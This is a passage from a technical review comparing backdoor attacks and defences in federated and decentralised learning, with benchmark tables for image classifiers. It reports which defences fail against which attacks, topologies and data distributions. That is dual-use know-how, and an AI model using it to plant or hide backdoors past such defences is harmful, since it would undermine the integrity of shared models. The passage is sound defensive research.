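| Clipping | 48.9% | 9.5% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100% |

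Krum and Multi-Krum did best against the patches, but Multi-Krum had an advantage because Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. Krum can also reduce accuracy sharply when data are uneven, as it did in the Lockdown experiments.

The ranking changed when attackers took part in only one round and scaled up their updates. Trimmed mean and clipping then reduced the attack success rate from 99.4% to below 1%, while Krum reduced it only to 75.8%. The scaled updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum tended to choose one of them.

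No defence in the table had any effect on IBA. This may be partly because an optimised trigger doesn't depend entirely on a backdoor. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers could fool the CIFAR-10 network up to 60% of the time before the attackers had poisoned it. Removing the backdoor completely would not fix this weakness, so neither pruning nor a perfect filter could be expected to bring the success rate close to zero.

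FLAME's results vary widely between studies. In BackFed, it caught only 11.5% of malicious updates in the fixed-patch attack. Lian and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round, but they used only four attackers. In their tests, FLAME rejected 78% of malicious updates. The attack success rate was 27.7% with FLAME, 9.4% with Multi-Krum and 71.5% with clipping and noise.

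The number of attackers strongly affects any such comparison. In 875 training runs, Lian and colleagues separated the effect of the Distributed Backdoor Attack's extra attackers from that of its divided trigger. Adding attackers raised the success rate in every setting they measured, by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. When they tuned the whole-trigger and divided-trigger versions equally, dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. The number of attackers may partly explain why client voting worked worse on CIFAR-10, where Wu and colleagues used four attackers, than on Fashion-MNIST, where they used one.

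### The same defences without a server

A node can run most of these filters on the models its neighbours send, but it has far fewer models to compare. If it has three neighbours and expects one attacker, Multi-Krum scores each model by its distance to just one other model. On a ring, where each node has two neighbours, Multi-Krum's formula leaves no other models to compare with.

Bouchiha and colleagues tested 13 defences in BackDFL's standard network of 20 nodes, three of them malicious, with ten neighbours per node. Five were designed for training without a server. The other eight came from server-based systems, and each node ran them locally. The attackers poisoned a quarter of their data and were active from round 30 to round 60. Neurotoxin is the weakest of the three attacks in the table, and IBA is the strongest. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. All figures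 are for the worst-affected honest node. Only the IID column uses evenly distributed data.

| Defence | Type | CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | CIFAR-10, A3FL | CIFAR-10, IBA | GTSRB (IID), IBA | GTSRB, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-Clip | Clipping | 25.8% | 38.8% | 84.0% | 80.6% | 74.6% |
| Weak-DP | Clipping and noise | 26.9% | 40.8% | 87.0% | 84.4% | 80.4% |
| SCCLIP | Clipping around the node's own model | 69.4% | 38.8% | 81.0% | 58.8% | 86.6% |
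| Trimmed mean | Discards extreme values | 26.1% | 41.7% | 87.0% | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| Multi-Krum | Distance between models | 20.5% | 77.6% | 79.3% | 4.6% | 84.1% |
| MMAD | Several distance measures | 17.8% | 62.5% | 76.9% | 8.3% | 83.3% |
| SPP | Similarity between models | 42.6% | 68.9% | 93.8% | 29.1% | 39.7% |
| DeepSight | Model inspection and clustering | 22.3% | 38.6% | 78.2% | 49.7% | 55.4% |
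| FLAME | Clustering, clipping and noise | 23.9% | 43.6% | 88.2% | 10.0% | 67.9% |
| DFL-Dual | Clustering and trust scores | 21.3% | 34.3% | 81.7% | 4.4% | 76.5% |
| UBAR | Distance, then loss on local data | 22.6% | 81.9% | 80.7% | 4.6% | 40.2% |
| BALANCE | Distance from the node's own model | 55.3% | 50.4% | 85.7% | 46.5% | 57.1% |
| ABALANCE | BALANCE with an adaptive limit | 48.5% | 48.6% | 91.2% | 8.2% | 37.0% |

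Every defence left IBA with a success rate above 67% on CIFAR-10, even with IID data. On GTSRB with IID data, six defences held it to 10% or less. Bouchiha and colleagues attribute the difference to CIFAR-10's classes being easier to confuse. This would fit the finding that optimised triggers can fool CIFAR-10 networks without a backdoor.

The defences gave much less protection on GTSRB when the data was non-IID. The attack success rate against Multi-Krum rose from 4.6% to 84.1%, and only ABALANCE, SPP and UBAR kept the rate below 50%. Some defences may have helped the attackers. With A3FL on non-IID GTSRB data, the attack success rate was 58.4% under plain averaging, in what appears to be the same setting, but it was higher under six of the defences, including Multi-Krum at 85.1% and SCCLIP at 89.8%. This is possibly because a filter that rejects honest models increases the attackers' share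 of the rest. If a node has two malicious neighbours out of ten and rejects four honest ones, the attackers' share rises from 20% to 33%.

ABALANCE is the benchmark authors' own version of BALANCE. Each node sets its limit for accepting a neighbour's model from the distances it observes, and the limit cannot loosen over time. Averaged over all three attacks, both datasets and both kinds of data, ABALANCE's attack success rate is 34.7%. The individual results give averages of 36.2% for FLAME and 36.5% for UBAR, although Bouchiha and colleagues report 34.1% for FLAME. These differences are too small to show that one defence is better.

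Ordinary training settings made a much larger difference. On GTSRB, reducing the batch size (the number of images per training step) from 32 to 16 raised ABALANCE's attack success rate from 7.4% to 57.6%. The rate was 22.9% with a batch size of 48.

#### Removing the server and changing the network

Bouchiha and colleagues tested the Neurotoxin attack with and without a central server, using a small neural network that sorts phone sensor data into six activities. Attackers made up 15% of participants in both settings. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and SPP kept the attack success rate between 16% and 21%. Without one, the rate reached nearly 100% under SPP, DeepSight and Weak-DP. Multi-Krum and FLAME also did worse than they had with a server, especially in larger networks.

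Bouchiha and colleagues give two reasons for this. Each node receives too few models to identify an unusual one, and the node's own model becomes contaminated as the backdoor spreads. Any defence that compares other models with the node's own then classifies a malicious model as normal.

They also tried six network shapes with the same data and attack. Only ABALANCE and UBAR suppressed the backdoor on all six, within six rounds of the end of the attack. The trimmed mean suppressed it immediately on five, but on a small-world network the backdoor's final success rate was still 43.9%. Norm-Clip, DeepSight and SPP recovered within 16 to 24 rounds on a ring but not within 50 rounds on networks with shortcuts between distant nodes. A defence that works on one network may therefore fail on another with the same data, attack and share of malicious nodes. The test was also easy, with a small model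 and a weak attack.

### Checks shared between neighbours

Having no server also gives the nodes one advantage, because several neighbours receive the same model and can compare what they find. ARGUS, by Biswas and colleagues, uses this to look for triggers. When a node receives a model, it does the following:

1. For each class, it searches for a small patch that moves its own images into that class. The search is adapted from DeTrigger and uses at most one image per class.
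2. If the best patch works more than half the time, it asks the sender's other neighbours what they found in the same model.
3. It rejects the model if enough of them found a similar patch. One is enough in most of the experiments.
4. If it rejects a neighbour's models twice in a row, it becomes suspicious, and another rejection in the next three rounds makes it exclude that neighbour permanently.

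False alarms depend on each node's own images, so different nodes should find different patches. A real trigger should look much the same to all of them. To compare two patches $a$ and $b$, ARGUS keeps the strongest 5% of their pixels and calculates the structural similarity, a standard measure for images, in small windows:

$$\frac{2\,\bar a\,\bar b+c}{\bar a^2+\bar b^2+c}\;\times\;\frac{2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)+c'}{\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)+c'}$$

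$\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the patches' average strengths in the window, $\mathrm{var}$ is the variance, $\mathrm{cov}$ (the covariance) measures whether the patches are strong in the same places, and $c$ and $c'$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The similarity of the two patches is the average over all windows. To set a threshold without knowing the trigger, Biswas and colleagues generated 10,000 pairs of random smooth patterns and chose the similarity that only 1% of pairs exceeded, which was 0.42 for CIFAR-10.

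The rule for excluding neighbours allows for mistakes. On CIFAR-10, nodes rejected about 80% of malicious models and 1.1% of honest ones. If rounds were independent, the probability of failing a given sequence of checks would be 0.8² × (1 − 0.2³), or about 63%, for an attacker and 0.011² × (1 − 0.989³), or about 0.0004%, for an honest node.

The main experiments used 16 nodes with three neighbours each. The table shows CIFAR-10 results with two attackers and moderately uneven data (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5), averaged over the honest nodes. Syros and colleagues' defence caps neighbours' updates more tightly than the node's own. In this test, the caps were 0.1 for neighbours' updates and 1.0 for the node's own, and clipping began only after 50 rounds.

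| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 72.4% |
| Two caps (Syros and colleagues) | 38.4% | 24.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 47.4% | 15.1% |
| ARGUS | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| Rejecting exactly the attackers' models | 54.7% | 0.1% |

ARGUS came close to the ideal defence in the last row. The two caps reduced accuracy below that of an undefended network, although their thresholds came from the original paper and might not suit these tests. With IID data, Multi-Krum did slightly better than ARGUS, with attack success rates of 0.1% and 1.6% respectively. The attackers in these tests ignored their neighbours' models to preserve the backdoor, so their own models drifted away and became easier for Multi-Krum to detect.

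ARGUS also kept the attack success rate to 1.6% with 32 nodes, four of them malicious. When attackers moved the patch to a random place in every round, the rate was 1.7%. ARGUS was less effective for nodes that had no honest witness to confirm a suspected attack. On a ring with two adjacent attackers, the honest nodes next to them had no such witness, and the backdoor worked 48.5% of the time on their models, compared with an average of 5.7% for the other honest nodes.

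All the triggers were patches, except for one pair of short lines. Biswas and colleagues did not test faint patterns spread over the whole image, nor did they test A3FL or IBA. Their results therefore can't be compared directly with BackDFL's, which also use the worst node instead of the average.

With ARGUS, each training round takes 3.7 to 9 times as long. The search time depends on the number of neighbours and classes, but not on the size of the network. The patches add almost nothing to the data that nodes exchange.

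These experiments all used small networks. BackDFL's largest had 50 nodes and ARGUS's had 32, while Syros and colleagues used up to 100 in their study of attacks. None of them shows how a defence would work with a thousand nodes, so the alternatives to pruning are also unproven at that scale.

### Where pruning could help

Pruning would be most useful after another defence has excluded the attackers. Even a good filter lets some malicious models through before it identifies the sender, and the backdoor then fades slowly. ARGUS can also exclude an honest node that has picked up the backdoor, since its models contain the same trigger. If that node could repair its model and its neighbours accepted its updates again, the network could keep learning from its data. Romandini and colleagues had good results with pruning in federated learning with a central server once they knew who the attackers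 were. The effect of pruning should last longer in a decentralised network for the same reason, since excluded attackers could not reintroduce the backdoor.

A node could also guide the pruning with a trigger that its neighbours have confirmed. The Neural Cleanse results suggest that this works when the reconstructed trigger is close to the real one. When it isn't, unlearning is safer. A node could try both methods on copies of its model and keep the version that loses less accuracy, as long as the confirmed trigger no longer works on it.

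Pruning adds less to clipping or Multi-Krum than to defences that identify the trigger. Because neither identifies one, the node would have to use a pruning method that doesn't need it, such as Adversarial Neuron Pruning. Any attacker whose updates the node kept accepting could then restore the backdoor.

| Defence | When it acts | What it needs | Main cost | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
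| Pruning without the trigger | After training | Usually clean images; no server | Little computing, some accuracy | Backdoors in neurons that ordinary inputs use |
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | After training | Clean images of every class; no server | A search for every class | Large triggers, or triggers it reconstructs badly |
| Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | When combining updates | Individual updates, and a guess at the number of attackers | Accuracy when data are uneven | Malicious updates that resemble honest ones |
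| Clipping and noise | When combining updates | A suitable cap; no server | Slower learning | Small malicious updates repeated over many rounds |
| FLAME | When combining updates | Enough honest updates to form a group | Loss of unusual honest updates | Optimised triggers, and attackers inside the main group |
| CRFL | During training and use | A server, and a limit on the attack's size | Many noisy copies for each answer | Backdoors larger than the guarantee covers |
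| Lockdown | During training | A server to count masks | Some accuracy when data are uneven | Backdoors in weights that most clients keep |
| DeTrigger | Before averaging | A server with clean images and individual updates | A search for every client and class | Triggers that aren't compact patches |
| ARGUS | Before averaging | Local images and honest neighbours; no server | Rounds 3.7 to 9 times as long | What a node absorbed before excluding the attacker; triggers that aren't patches |
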